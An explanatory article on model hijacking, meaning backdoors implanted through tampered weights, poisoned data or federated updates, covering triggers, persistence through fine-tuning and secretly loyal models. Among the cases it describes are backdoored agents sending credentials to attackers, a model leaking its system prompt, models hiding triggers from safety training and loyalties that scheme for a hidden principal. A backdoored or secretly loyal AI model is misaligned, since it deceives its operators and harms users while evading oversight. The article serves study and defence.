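# Model hijacking of generative AI through compromised updates and tampered pre-trained models

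## What model hijacking means

Model hijacking is an attack in which someone other than a model's owner gains lasting control over how the model behaves. The attacker either corrupts an update the owner makes to the model or supplies a tampered model that others believe is sound. This matters especially for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, because few organisations build such models from scratch. Most adapt a model that somebody else trained and keep changing it for as long as they use it. At each step, they rely on data and files from people they have usually never met.

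### How a generative model comes to be and keeps changing

A generative model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight, or parameter. A model often has billions of weights, which together determine what it produces for a given input. An algorithm sets the weights during training by measuring the error in the model's output and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. The finished file contains a very long list of numbers, with no line that states what the model will do.

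The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of developing a generative AI model. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. Next, they build it into a product. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. After release, developers monitor the product and keep adjusting it, often through more fine-tuning, which avoids repeating pre-training.

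A parameter update is any change to a model's weights after initialization, from a single training step to a whole new release. The definition is broad because an attacker can target any of these changes.

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own machines and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. People often call these models open-source, though open-weight is more exact. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that nobody can recall such a model once it is released. They are discussing misuse, but the same is true of a tampered copy, because the publisher can take down the page but can't remove the copies people have already downloaded. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute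 found that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

People share these models on model hubs, which are public sites such as Hugging Face. A hub hosts developers' original releases, versions that others have fine-tuned, and adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour when added to it. In The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*, Liav Caspi, co-founder of the security firm Legit Security, said that when the owner of a Hugging Face model updates it, products that use the model switch to the new version automatically.

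In generative AI, separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Whoever comes last in this chain would want the model's provenance, a verifiable record of where it came from and what people did to it, but often there is none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the scarcity of public information about how developers make their models among the main gaps in the evidence.

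### Backdoors and triggers

Suppose a dental practice uses software to draft replies to patients' e-mails. A software firm built it by downloading an open-weight chat model from a hub, fine-tuning it on dental correspondence and adding a third-party adapter to make the tone friendlier. Every few months the firm installs a new version. Somewhere along this chain, an attacker alters the weights. The replies stay correct and polite, except when a message mentions a particular small insurer. Then the model tells the patient that the check-up can wait another year. The staff could read hundreds of drafts without seeing this hidden behaviour, which is called a backdoor. The mention of the insurer is its trigger.

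Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a similar hypothetical example of a model that finds cavities in dental images. After developers have built the model into diagnostic tools and medical platforms, a stranger replaces it with a compromised one under the same name.

Vassilev and colleagues define a trojan as a hidden malicious change of this kind whose trigger, which they call a "backdoor pattern", is rare in normal operation. They write that a common trigger would spoil the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. A hijacked model does not need a trigger, however. An attacker might retrain the dental model to recommend one brand of toothpaste in every letter. That would also be lasting control, but anyone who read a few letters would see the pattern.

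### Competing meanings of the term

"Model hijacking" first had a narrower meaning in the research literature. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, used it for an attack on image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories. The attacker plants examples in the training data so that the finished model can also do a second task of the attacker's choosing. The attack succeeds only if the model still does its original job about as well as before, the planted examples look like the owner's own data, and the second task works.

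This version harms the model's owner in two ways. The first is what Salem and colleagues call an accountability risk. In their example, an ordinary image classifier doubles as a face-recognition tool for pornographic films, and the unsuspecting owner could be held responsible. The second is parasitic computing, in which the attacker runs a service on a model that someone else pays to host. In *Two-in-One*, Si, Backes and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to models that generate text. In their example, an attacker uses a public translation model to grade how toxic a text is, and holds a public competition on it at the owner's expense. Salem and colleagues quote hosting prices of only $0.11 to $2.44 an hour, so the blame seems to be the more serious harm.

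This attacker has to come back and use the model. People who want a translation still get a good one and lose nothing. In the dental practice, by contrast, the attacker may never return to the model, and the patients suffer.

In the broader sense, hijacking means lasting control over how a model behaves, gained through its weights or through the model that people receive. It does not require a second task. This sense includes the narrow attack, because planted training data change the weights. It also includes the usage in *Merge Hijacking* (2025), where the attacker uploads a model with a backdoor and waits for others to merge it with theirs, combining the weights of several models into one. Salem and colleagues instead regard a backdoor as a special case of hijacking, in which the hidden task is merely to give one fixed answer whenever the trigger appears.

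RAND's *Model Manipulation* describes something close to the broad sense of model hijacking under another name. In its account, an attacker "alters, replaces, or steals a pretrained model" and embeds malicious functions in the weights, the architecture, the configuration or the environment in which the model runs. The routes include compromised suppliers, insiders, stolen credentials and tampered packaging. RAND rates such attacks as moderately difficult, but easier than they used to be because open repositories have grown while controls on provenance remain weak. Its definition is wider than hijacking in that it includes theft, since copying a model without changing the original gives the thief no control over how the original behaves.

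Other sources use the word even more loosely. The Information used it in a headline about attackers who re-register abandoned model names on Hugging Face. This is a route to hijacking because the name then points to an altered model. Straiker's *Model hijacking* (2025), a security vendor's glossary entry, applies the term to four things: stolen access to hosted models, poisoned training, attacks on AI agents, and manipulation of a model's step-by-step reasoning.

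Stolen access differs from other forms of model hijacking because the model still behaves as its owner intended. The attacker uses stolen cloud credentials to run up the victim's bill, which Straiker says can reach $46,000 a day, or $100,000 in extreme cases. Business Standard reported in August 2026 that the security company CrowdStrike had named "cost harvesting", the deliberate inflation of a victim's AI bill, as the most common technique of its class over the past year. Changing the password stops this kind of attack but does not repair a model whose weights have been altered.

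US government documents can add to the confusion because they use "hijacking" for an attack that leaves the model's weights untouched. NIST treats "agent hijacking" as another name for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail or web page that an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer) will later read. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used the phrase in that sense in a request for information in the Federal Register (2026). The request, as quoted by MeriTalk, lists "hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits" as threats, which separates backdoors from hijacking.

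### How NIST and the BSI sort the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues' NIST taxonomy has no class named model hijacking. It sorts attacks largely by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data, while in model poisoning the attacker uses "model control", which the glossary defines as the capability to control the model's parameters.

They explain model control differently for predictive and generative AI. For predictive models, which classify or forecast, the attacker inserts a trojan into the model or sends malicious updates in federated learning, where many participants send parameter updates to a server that combines them. For generative models, the attacker changes the parameters through a company's public fine-tuning service, or directly if the weights are openly available.

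Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has model control over the copy. A hobbyist who retrains her own copy so that it no longer refuses certain requests is using the same capability as an attacker who plants a backdoor, though Vassilev and colleagues list her activity separately, as fine-tuning circumvention. She isn't hijacking anyone by doing this, but she would begin to if she uploaded the changed copy and passed it off as the developer's original. Hijacking is therefore the use of model control against people who believe they have a different model.

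*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023; revised January 2025), a guide for companies and public authorities from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), also has a separate entry on "Model/Weight Poisoning". It describes how people exchange models and their weights through public repositories, where someone may alter the weights directly, inject code into the stored model, or retrain the model on harmful data and pass it on. For example, a model fine-tuned on a discriminatory dataset may make discriminatory statements. Alt, Ibisch and colleagues add that with so many people and companies involved, it can be hard to trace a weakness to whoever caused it.

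Both bodies classify the central case, in which an attacker alters a model and then offers it for download, as model poisoning. Their agreement is a little less significant than it seems, because Alt and colleagues cite NIST in this entry. Both also treat data poisoning as a separate category, though it too can create a backdoor. The two are hard for a victim to tell apart, because the finished weights have no label showing whether someone edited them or planted examples in the training data.

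Two of the sources include cases that are not hijacking. The German entry covers retraining on bad data even when no one meant harm, but hijacking requires an attacker. Alt and colleagues count "knowledge poisoning" among the poisoning attacks, in which the attacker inserts false documents into the collection that a model consults when it answers. NIST calls control over such documents "resource control" and classes the attack as indirect prompt injection. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is not hijacking either.

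*prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, gives a third, narrower official wording. It limits model poisoning to the manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". Read literally, this covers a software firm that fine-tunes a tampered model, but not a dental practice that downloads one and runs it unchanged.

Even "data poisoning" means different things to different communities. Salem and colleagues use the term only for attacks that make a model less accurate, and treat backdoors and hijacking as separate attacks. NIST uses it for any attack through the training data, whatever the aim. If data poisoning is defined NIST's way, hijacking includes the poisoning attacks that give an attacker control of the model's behaviour, but not those that only make the model worse.

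### Prompt injection, jailbreaking and theft

Readers can distinguish hijacking from the attacks that reporters and vendors often mention alongside it by asking what the attacker changes, how long the effect lasts, and who is harmed.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | How long it lasts | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hijacking | The weights, or the model that others receive | Until someone replaces or repairs the model | The owner and everyone who relies on the output |
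| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads while at work | One interaction or session, or as long as the planted text remains | The user or operator of the application |
| Jailbreaking | The attacker's own request to the model | One interaction or session | Targets of the forbidden output, and the developer |
| Weight theft | Nothing in the original model | As long as the thief keeps the copy | The owner |

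Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. For example, a stranger might send the dental practice a message containing an order to forward other patients' details, and the model may treat that order as an instruction from the practice. Jailbreaking uses the same channel, but the attacker is the user, who wants an answer that the developer has tried to block. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classes both as non-persistent because the unsafe behaviour is limited to a single interaction or session. The practice can escape it by starting a new conversation, but this doesn't help with a hijacked model, because the new conversation runs on the same altered weights.

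How long an attack lasts does not always show whether it is hijacking. A false document in the practice's reference files can mislead the model across sessions for months, until somebody deletes it. This is not hijacking, because the attacker changed the files and not the model. After a hijacking, the victim has to fix the model itself, since deleting a document does not remove a backdoor from the weights.

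The attacks can also be combined. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning training data so that a model drops its restrictions whenever a certain word or phrase appears. To an observer this would look like a jailbreak, since the safeguards fail after a user types something. But the weakness came from the attacker's training data, and anyone who knows the phrase can exploit it for as long as the model stays in service.

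Model theft differs from hijacking in that the attacker copies the model instead of altering it. A thief may copy the file of weights. Vassilev and colleagues describe a slower method, model extraction, in which the attacker queries a hosted model and infers its design or parameters from the answers. They report that exact extraction has proved impossible and that attackers instead aim for a model that performs about as well. Alt and colleagues describe extraction as making a "shadow or clone model", perhaps to save the cost of assembling training data. In either case the owner loses a secret or a commercial advantage, while the owner's customers notice nothing because their model has not changed. Theft can still put those customers at risk later. Vassilev and colleagues warn that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, since an attacker who knows the weights can plan with full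 knowledge of the target.

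## How an implanted behaviour works inside a model

A backdoor makes a model give the output the attacker chose when a trigger is present, and its ordinary output otherwise. A programmer would write this rule as an "if" statement, but a neural network encodes it in its weights. In the dental practice's model, the same weights that give its letters correct spelling and a polite tone also make it treat one insurer's patients differently.

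*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced such backdoors, illustrates how they can work with two networks that process the same photograph. One identifies the object, the other checks only for the trigger, and a final layer lets the second network's output override the first's. An attacker can't normally add a second network, because the customer has specified the design, but training can find weights that do both jobs in one network. Gu and colleagues point out that neural networks are partly meant to recognise properties of inputs and treat inputs with those properties differently. They therefore expected backdoors to remain a threat even if researchers fixed other weaknesses of these models.

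Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, looked for the rule inside a language model with about four billion weights. Such a model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next. The trigger in this experiment was a property of the whole input, not a particular word. The team trained a simple classifier to tell from each layer's numbers whether the input had the property. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the classifier's score dropped to 0.90 in the late layers of a clean model but stayed at 1.0 through the last layer of the backdoored one. So both models registered the property early on, but the clean one partly lost this information, which its task didn't require, while the backdoored one kept it until it could affect the answer.

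The learned rule is also less exact than a rule written in code. Wen and colleagues found that inputs that almost met the condition sometimes triggered the behaviour too.

### Two goals and how to measure them

Let f(x) stand for the backdoored model's output on an input x, and g(x) for the output of an honestly trained model. Let x′ be the same input with the trigger in it, and t the output the attacker wants. The attacker then has two goals:

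- f(x) ≈ g(x) for ordinary input
- f(x′) = t for triggered input

Gu and colleagues describe the goal of normal behaviour as passing the customer's accuracy test. The customer holds back some examples, measures the model's accuracy on them and rejects any model that falls below a set mark. The attacker has to reach that mark without seeing the examples. On triggered input, some attackers don't need a particular t and will accept any answer that differs from g(x′).

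Researchers measure each goal separately. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. For ordinary inputs, researchers compare the model's performance with a clean model's.

An attack success rate means little unless it is compared with how often a clean model produces the same output. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, the model sorted news stories by topic, and the attacker's chosen answer was one of the topics. A clean model gave that answer on 25% of the test inputs, so a 25% success rate would have shown no effect from the attack. The backdoored versions reached about 97% to 100%. When the target is something a clean model practically never does, such as sending a password file to a stranger, even a 2% success rate is a serious result.

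On ordinary news stories, the same model's accuracy fell from 91.68% to 91.01%, a drop too small for anyone to notice. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it fell by about 5.6 percentage points. The attacker's two goals can evidently conflict, and performance seems to decline more on harder tasks.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a false triggering rate, the share of ordinary inputs on which the malicious behaviour appears without the trigger. This rate matters because random activations will reveal the backdoor. The study found no false triggering in 100 ordinary inputs at any stage of the reinforcement learning it tested, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

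Neither measure shows who would set off the trigger in practice. Wen and colleagues complain that earlier work often left this vague. In their first scenario, the attacker also uses the finished product and supplies the trigger on purpose. In the second, the users are victims who set it off without knowing, like the dental patient who mentions her insurer. To test the second scenario, they built a backdoor whose condition an ordinary conversation could eventually meet. The model tried to e-mail the conversation to an outsider in 78% of the 32 trials that clearly met the condition, and in 1% of conversations that were well short of it. They call this a proof of concept, because the damage depends on whether the surrounding software carries out the model's requests without asking a person.

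### From street signs to generated text and pictures

Gu and colleagues began with a network that reads handwritten digits and then moved on to American street signs. Their backdoored classifier mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign, while its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. They then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might after downloading it. The trigger still made the retrained classifier perform 25% worse on average, although the attacker no longer controlled which wrong answer it gave.

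A classifier can only choose from a fixed list of answers. As researchers moved from images to language, the triggers became words, then sentence structures and writing styles, and the output could be any text a model can write. Zhan and colleagues describe a further step to agents, which are models that use tools to act on someone's behalf. They list experiments by others in which backdoored agents made unauthorised purchases and disclosed sensitive data. An attack success rate for an agent therefore counts actions, and a single success may be enough to cause harm.

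Image generators came next. Most are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to real pictures step by step until nothing recognisable is left, and the model learns to reverse the steps. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) presented what they believed to be the first backdoor in a diffusion model. Their model made normal faces from ordinary noise, but when the noise contained the outline of glasses, it always produced the same picture of a cat.

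Chou and colleagues call the two goals "high utility" and "high specificity". They imagine a customer who downloads the model, computes standard scores for picture quality and accepts the model if the scores match those the publisher advertised. A model with high utility passes this check by definition. Chen says in IBM Research's *AI diffusion models can be tricked into generating manipulated images* that the attacker needs only the pre-trained model, not its training data. The article adds that developers use a similar technique to watermark diffusion models so that they can later prove ownership. The mechanism is the same as in an attack, except that the model's owner implants the hidden response.

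The face generator took no written prompt, unlike the image tools that most people use. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of attack, describes how researchers later extended it to text-to-image models, including by tampering with only the text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) describes such attacks on Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model with several text encoders. On ordinary prompts, the backdoored models scored between 13.8 and 15.8 for how well the picture matched the prompt, compared with 15.03 for the clean model. Picture quality, measured on 10,000 images, was slightly worse. Backdoors that replaced the whole picture reduced quality more than those that changed one object or the style.

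Attack success is harder to measure for image generators than for classifiers, because it requires judging whether an image shows what the attacker wanted. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), which tests models carrying backdoors from several attackers at once, uses human judges and software that scores how well an image matches a text. People judged 100 images per model, with one person per image. Success rates for image generators are therefore less certain than those for classifiers, even when papers report both to the same number of decimal places.

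### The hidden second task

Salem and colleagues use "model hijacking" in a narrower sense, in which the hidden rule has to do a whole second task. A backdoor is the special case in which that task is to give one fixed answer. They set four requirements for a successful attack. The first three are that the original task is unharmed, the planted examples look like the owner's own data, and the hidden task works. The fourth concerns the disguise that the attacker applies to each hidden-task input, using the same tool that disguised the planted examples. Without that disguise, the model should give more or less random answers. If the owner of a hijacked image classifier became suspicious and showed it a few undisguised faces, the answers would look like nonsense, because only someone with the attacker's tool could use the hidden task.

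In experiments by Salem and colleagues, hijacked models performed an easy hidden task almost perfectly and harder ones less accurately. When the hidden task was reading handwritten digits, which is about the easiest task in the field, the models read over 99% of the digits correctly. A hijacked face classifier lost no accuracy on its original task, and a model that sorted small pictures of animals and vehicles lost less than 1%. When the hidden task was sorting the animals and vehicles, accuracy on it was 58.6%, and when it was classifying faces, accuracy was 73.7%, again with a negligible loss on the original task. The animals and vehicles fall into ten categories, so guessing would give about 10%. The model had clearly learned something, but it was wrong about two times in five, which is too often for a service that needs to attract many customers.

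Si and colleagues got better results from models that generate text. A hijacked translation model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with 84.63% accuracy and sorted news stories by topic with 93.30%. A hijacked summarizer reached 89.79% and 92.44% on two sets of film reviews. Guessing would be right half the time for reviews and a quarter of the time for news, so the news result is more impressive. The models still translated and summarized as normal, but the wording of their output also carried the hidden answer for anyone who knew how to read it. Si and colleagues consider text generators natural targets because an English sentence has many acceptable German translations, which leaves room to choose among them.

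Both of these attacks had a limit: the hidden task could not have more categories than the original one. *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed this limit and hid tasks with up to four times as many categories. It compared each hijacked model with a clean one and reported scores above 85% on the hidden task for most datasets and about 98% on the original. But it assumes a much stronger attacker. Salem's attacker only needs to plant training examples, whereas He's controls the whole training process and can later see the raw scores behind the model's answers. He's attacker also keeps an extra layer that converts those scores into the hidden task's categories. Because this step happens outside the published model, it is debatable how much of the hidden task the victim's model performs.

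The owner risks being blamed for the hidden service and paying for its computing. The computing cost looks small at hosting prices, but Si and colleagues also quote a charge of $5.00 per 1,000 texts processed. At that rate, grading a million texts for a public competition would cost the owner $5,000. *Vera Verto* (2024) extends the attack to hidden tasks that use a different kind of data from the original task, such as a text task hidden in an image classifier, but still treats blame as the main threat.

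All of these victims were specialised models, and an attacker has less reason to hijack a general-purpose one. Nobody needs to hijack a chat model to make it grade toxic comments or sort news stories, because it will do so when asked. Hijacking would not give the attacker free computing either. Salem and colleagues assume that the public can use the victim's model at no cost, but a paid service would still charge the attacker's own account for the hidden task.

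An attacker could still gain access to a task that the developer has blocked, or to an answer hidden inside a harmless one. Both are also conditional behaviours, so the ordinary idea of a backdoor covers them. Backdoors in language models are no longer limited to a single fixed answer. One of Wen and colleagues' models revealed its system prompt, the private instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. It did this with prompts that had not been in its training data, and often even when the prompt was a random string of characters. It had learned a rule closer to "copy out your instructions" than to any particular text. In such models, a backdoor and a hidden task differ mostly in degree.

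### Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

Developers usually test a model by checking its outputs on a sample of inputs. Even a large sample covers only a tiny fraction of what people might type.

Suppose, for illustration, that a trigger appears in one prompt in a million and a tester tries 100,000 random prompts. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is 0.999999^100,000, or about 0.905, so the tester has only about a 9.5% chance of seeing it even once. Testing a million prompts would raise this to 63%, and reaching 95% would take about three million. Yet a popular service that handled ten million prompts a day would receive the same trigger about ten times daily.

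A backdoor can be harder to find by testing than this example suggests. The example assumes that the trigger occurs naturally, but an attacker who plans to supply it could choose something no ordinary person would type, and random testing would then never find it. The example also assumes that the backdoor works every time and that the tester recognises the result. In the dental practice, the triggered reply is a courteous letter saying that a check-up can wait another year, and only someone who knew the patient's history would see anything wrong.

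Average scores hide the problem further. If the tester met the trigger once in 100,000 prompts and marked the answer wrong, the model's accuracy would fall by a thousandth of a percentage point, and the error would look like an ordinary mistake.

Ordinary tests do catch clumsy backdoors, though. Zhan and colleagues' largest model, with 30 billion weights, solved 33.7% of a set of 300 programming tasks before they added the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. The attack then had a success rate of 100%, but anyone who compared the tampered copy's score with the original's published score would have known that the model had changed.

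### How much survives later training

The software firm in the dental example fine-tuned its model before delivery, but this may not have removed the hidden rule. The firm's examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model that its triggered output is wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning weakens the rule only as a side effect, when the weights that carry it change for some other reason. Since the work on Swedish street signs, researchers have studied whether this removes the rule completely.

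The best-known result comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models with backdoors and then applied the methods developers used to make models safe. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) lists these methods as fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from people's ratings of answers, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors could survive all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved better in tests while keeping the hidden behaviour. Zhan and colleagues mention that in one configuration the triggered behaviour became slightly more common during reinforcement learning. Hubinger's team suggested that random noise or the model's growing ability might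 explain the increase.

Later experiments with ordinary fine-tuning had more mixed results. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) put backdoored models through several rounds of fine-tuning. Backdoors made by established methods lost 50% to 70% of their effect, while one that the team had designed to last kept more than 99%. They also found that techniques meant to stop a model from forgetting old skills while it learns new ones tended to preserve the backdoor too, since it is also something the model learned earlier.

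Wen and colleagues had used programming tasks to train the model that revealed its system prompt. When they fine-tuned it to sort news stories, the attack success rate fell to about 40%. The fine-tuned model sorted the news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean copy. A firm that checked only accuracy on its new task could not have told which copy it had started from.

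Developers commonly turn a model into a programming agent in two stages. They fine-tune it on examples of solved tasks, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and a score rewards good attempts. Zhan and colleagues followed backdoors through both stages. When the trigger was present, the backdoored models issued a command that would have sent stored credentials to an attacker. The team tested an ordinary backdoor and a version strengthened before release, in models of three sizes. The ordinary backdoor started at a 100% success rate in all three.

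| Weights in the model | Version of the backdoor | Success after fine-tuning | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Strengthened | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Strengthened | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely reduced what remained. Further fine-tuning of the seven-billion-parameter model on the same data weakened the backdoor more but did not remove it. In that model, the ordinary backdoor succeeded in 2% of cases when the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, and in 20% when it appeared at a random point.

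In that early-trigger test, the success rate of the ordinary backdoor in the 30-billion model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so chance could produce a gap of that size, and Zhan and colleagues say they don't know whether the increases would recur. The evidence that the backdoor can strengthen is therefore much weaker than the evidence that some of it survives. The models were also poor at programming. After all the training, the seven-billion model solved 9% of the programming tasks and the 30-billion model about 5%, so a developer might well have abandoned either of them before release.

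A backdoor that rarely works can still be dangerous, because an attacker who can present the trigger repeatedly may need only one success. If each attempt worked 2% of the time, independently of the others, fifty attempts would have about a 64% chance of at least one success. A lower success rate also makes the backdoor harder to detect, so partial cleaning can hide a backdoor better than no cleaning. In the earlier illustration, 100,000 random tests would have about a 2% chance of revealing a backdoor that works on one triggered prompt in five, down from 9.5%.

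These studies used different models, later training and implanted behaviours, so their results can't be combined into a single survival rate for backdoors. They do show that a buyer can't assume that fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose has removed a backdoor, and that an attacker who plans for later training can make a backdoor much more likely to survive it.

### Simple triggers and secret loyalties

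In every backdoor described so far, the attacker decided in advance when the model would misbehave and what it would do. Some writers worry about a model that would work out both for itself.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on threats to American AI systems, distinguish three ways to make a model serve an attacker. The crudest is a constant bias, such as a political slant in everything the model writes. It needs no trigger, but they consider it the least worrying because anyone who asks enough questions on the subject will find it. The second is a basic backdoor activated by a trigger, which they describe as already feasible. The third is a "sophisticated secret loyalty", which would lead the model to scheme to advance somebody's interests in any situation, without needing a trigger.

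*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without the operators, auditors or users knowing. That actor, called the principal, might be a foreign government or an executive of the company that made the model. The definition includes some ordinary backdoors, so *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same group's work, sorts loyalties by when the model acts and what it does. The model may act only under a narrow condition or look for opportunities all the time, and it may take one fixed action or choose whatever would help the principal most. A backdoored model that inserts the same flaw into a program whenever it sees a password is at one extreme, and a model that behaves like a corrupt official who needs no instructions is at the other.

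Published experiments have produced only narrow secret loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes small models that favoured a particular politician, but only under set conditions. The summary leaves open whether anyone could build the broad kind with current methods. It also mentions that in July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a chat model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. The company said that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The case shows that a widely used model can defer to one person without its users being told, but it is not evidence of hijacking, since nobody has shown that an attacker caused it.

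Besides lacking a trigger, a secretly loyal model would need abilities that a standard backdoor does not. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* compares a standard backdoor to a reflex, because the model has learned to produce a certain output under a certain condition and need not represent anyone's interests. A loyal model would have to know who its principal was and what that principal wanted, notice opportunities, weigh the risk of discovery and choose an action that suited the moment. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and independence for this, but thought that models might acquire them in the near future. On that view, the main obstacle is the models' limited capability, and this obstacle shrinks as models improve, even if attackers learn nothing new.

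According to the essay, a loyalty may also be difficult to implant because it would have to hold up in situations the attacker never thought of, while a simple backdoor only has to teach a model one association. A loyalty would therefore probably take many more training examples, though nobody has measured how many. Researchers have made a model name the United Kingdom as its favourite country by training it on data from which they had filtered every open reference to the country. The essay describes a model that secretly plans on a country's behalf as a large step beyond this, and says it is not known whether the same method could produce one.

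## Compromised training and parameter updates

To implant a backdoor or a secret loyalty, an attacker has to influence at least one of the updates that produce a model's weights. Some updates come from strangers by design, while others depend on public web text, user ratings or the honesty of a few engineers. The access an attacker needs therefore ranges from an internet connection to a job at the developer.

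### Federated learning

Federated learning lets many participants train one model without handing over their data. A phone maker, for example, might use it to train a keyboard that predicts the next word without collecting its customers' private messages. A central server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone trains its copy on its own messages and returns only the changes to the weights. The server averages the changes, applies the result to the shared model and starts another round.

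Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the averaging step like this:

Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ + (η/n) · Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Gₜ)

Gₜ is the shared model at round t, Lᵢ is participant i's copy after training, and n is the total number of participants. The sum covers the m participants that the server picked for the round. The factor η sets how far the shared model moves. If η = n/m, the new shared model is the plain average of the m trained copies.

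Suppose the server picks all 100 participants and takes a plain average of their proposed changes to each weight. Ninety-nine honest participants each propose raising one weight by 0.1, so their changes add up to 9.9. If the hundredth proposes lowering it by 0.1, the sum is 9.8 and the weight rises by 0.098, close to the 0.1 the others proposed. But the formula doesn't limit the size of a change. If the hundredth participant submits −109.9, the sum is −100 and the weight falls by 1. One participant can override the other ninety-nine in this way on every weight in the model.

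A size cap removes most of the attacker's power. If the server shrinks every change larger than 0.2 to 0.2, the attacker can bring the sum down only to 9.7, and the weight still rises by 0.097. In practice, a server would cap the overall size of a participant's update, not each number in it. But the cap doesn't identify the attacker, and small malicious changes can add up over many rounds or with many accomplices. A tight cap also shrinks the useful changes that honest participants send.

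Bagdasaryan and colleagues called the uncapped attack "model replacement" and tried it on an image classifier and a word predictor trained on Reddit posts. An attacker selected by the server in a single round could give the shared model 100% accuracy on the hidden task. In a word-prediction experiment with 80,000 participants, an attacker who controlled eight of them reached 50% accuracy on the hidden task. An attacker who could poison participants' training data, but not alter their updates directly, needed to control 400 to do the same. Four years later, *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) reported over 90% success on a simple text-classification dataset when the attacker controlled 0.1% of the participants.

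The owner of the shared model can't inspect the training data, because the purpose of the method is to keep that data private. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the server see the sum of the updates but no individual one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this makes the attack easier, since the server can neither spot an abnormal update nor trace it to a participant. The server also has difficulty enforcing a simple cap on the size of each update, because it can't measure updates individually.

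However, honest participants keep changing the weights after the attack, and Vassilev and colleagues write that most such backdoors fade from the shared model unless the compromised participants take part regularly. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker controlling fewer than 1% of the participants could keep a backdoor from fading. They also count an attack as a success if the backdoor works well for even one round, which is reasonable if the owner might release the model at that point.

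#### Robust averaging

A server that can see individual updates can replace the plain average with a rule that gives outliers less influence, such as taking the median of the proposed changes or using Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours. These rules rely on honest updates being similar. But people use federated learning because participants have different data, so a hospital with unusual patients may look like an attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack stronger. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that determined attackers can get past most of these rules, and that limiting the size of updates and adding noise help to some extent but usually reduce accuracy.

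Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, tested robust rules on language models with seven billion parameters. In their scenario, every participant is honest, but an outsider has planted poisoned examples in public data that the participants use. With ten participants and 10% of training examples poisoned, the backdoor worked on 93% to almost 100% of triggered inputs, depending on the model and dataset.

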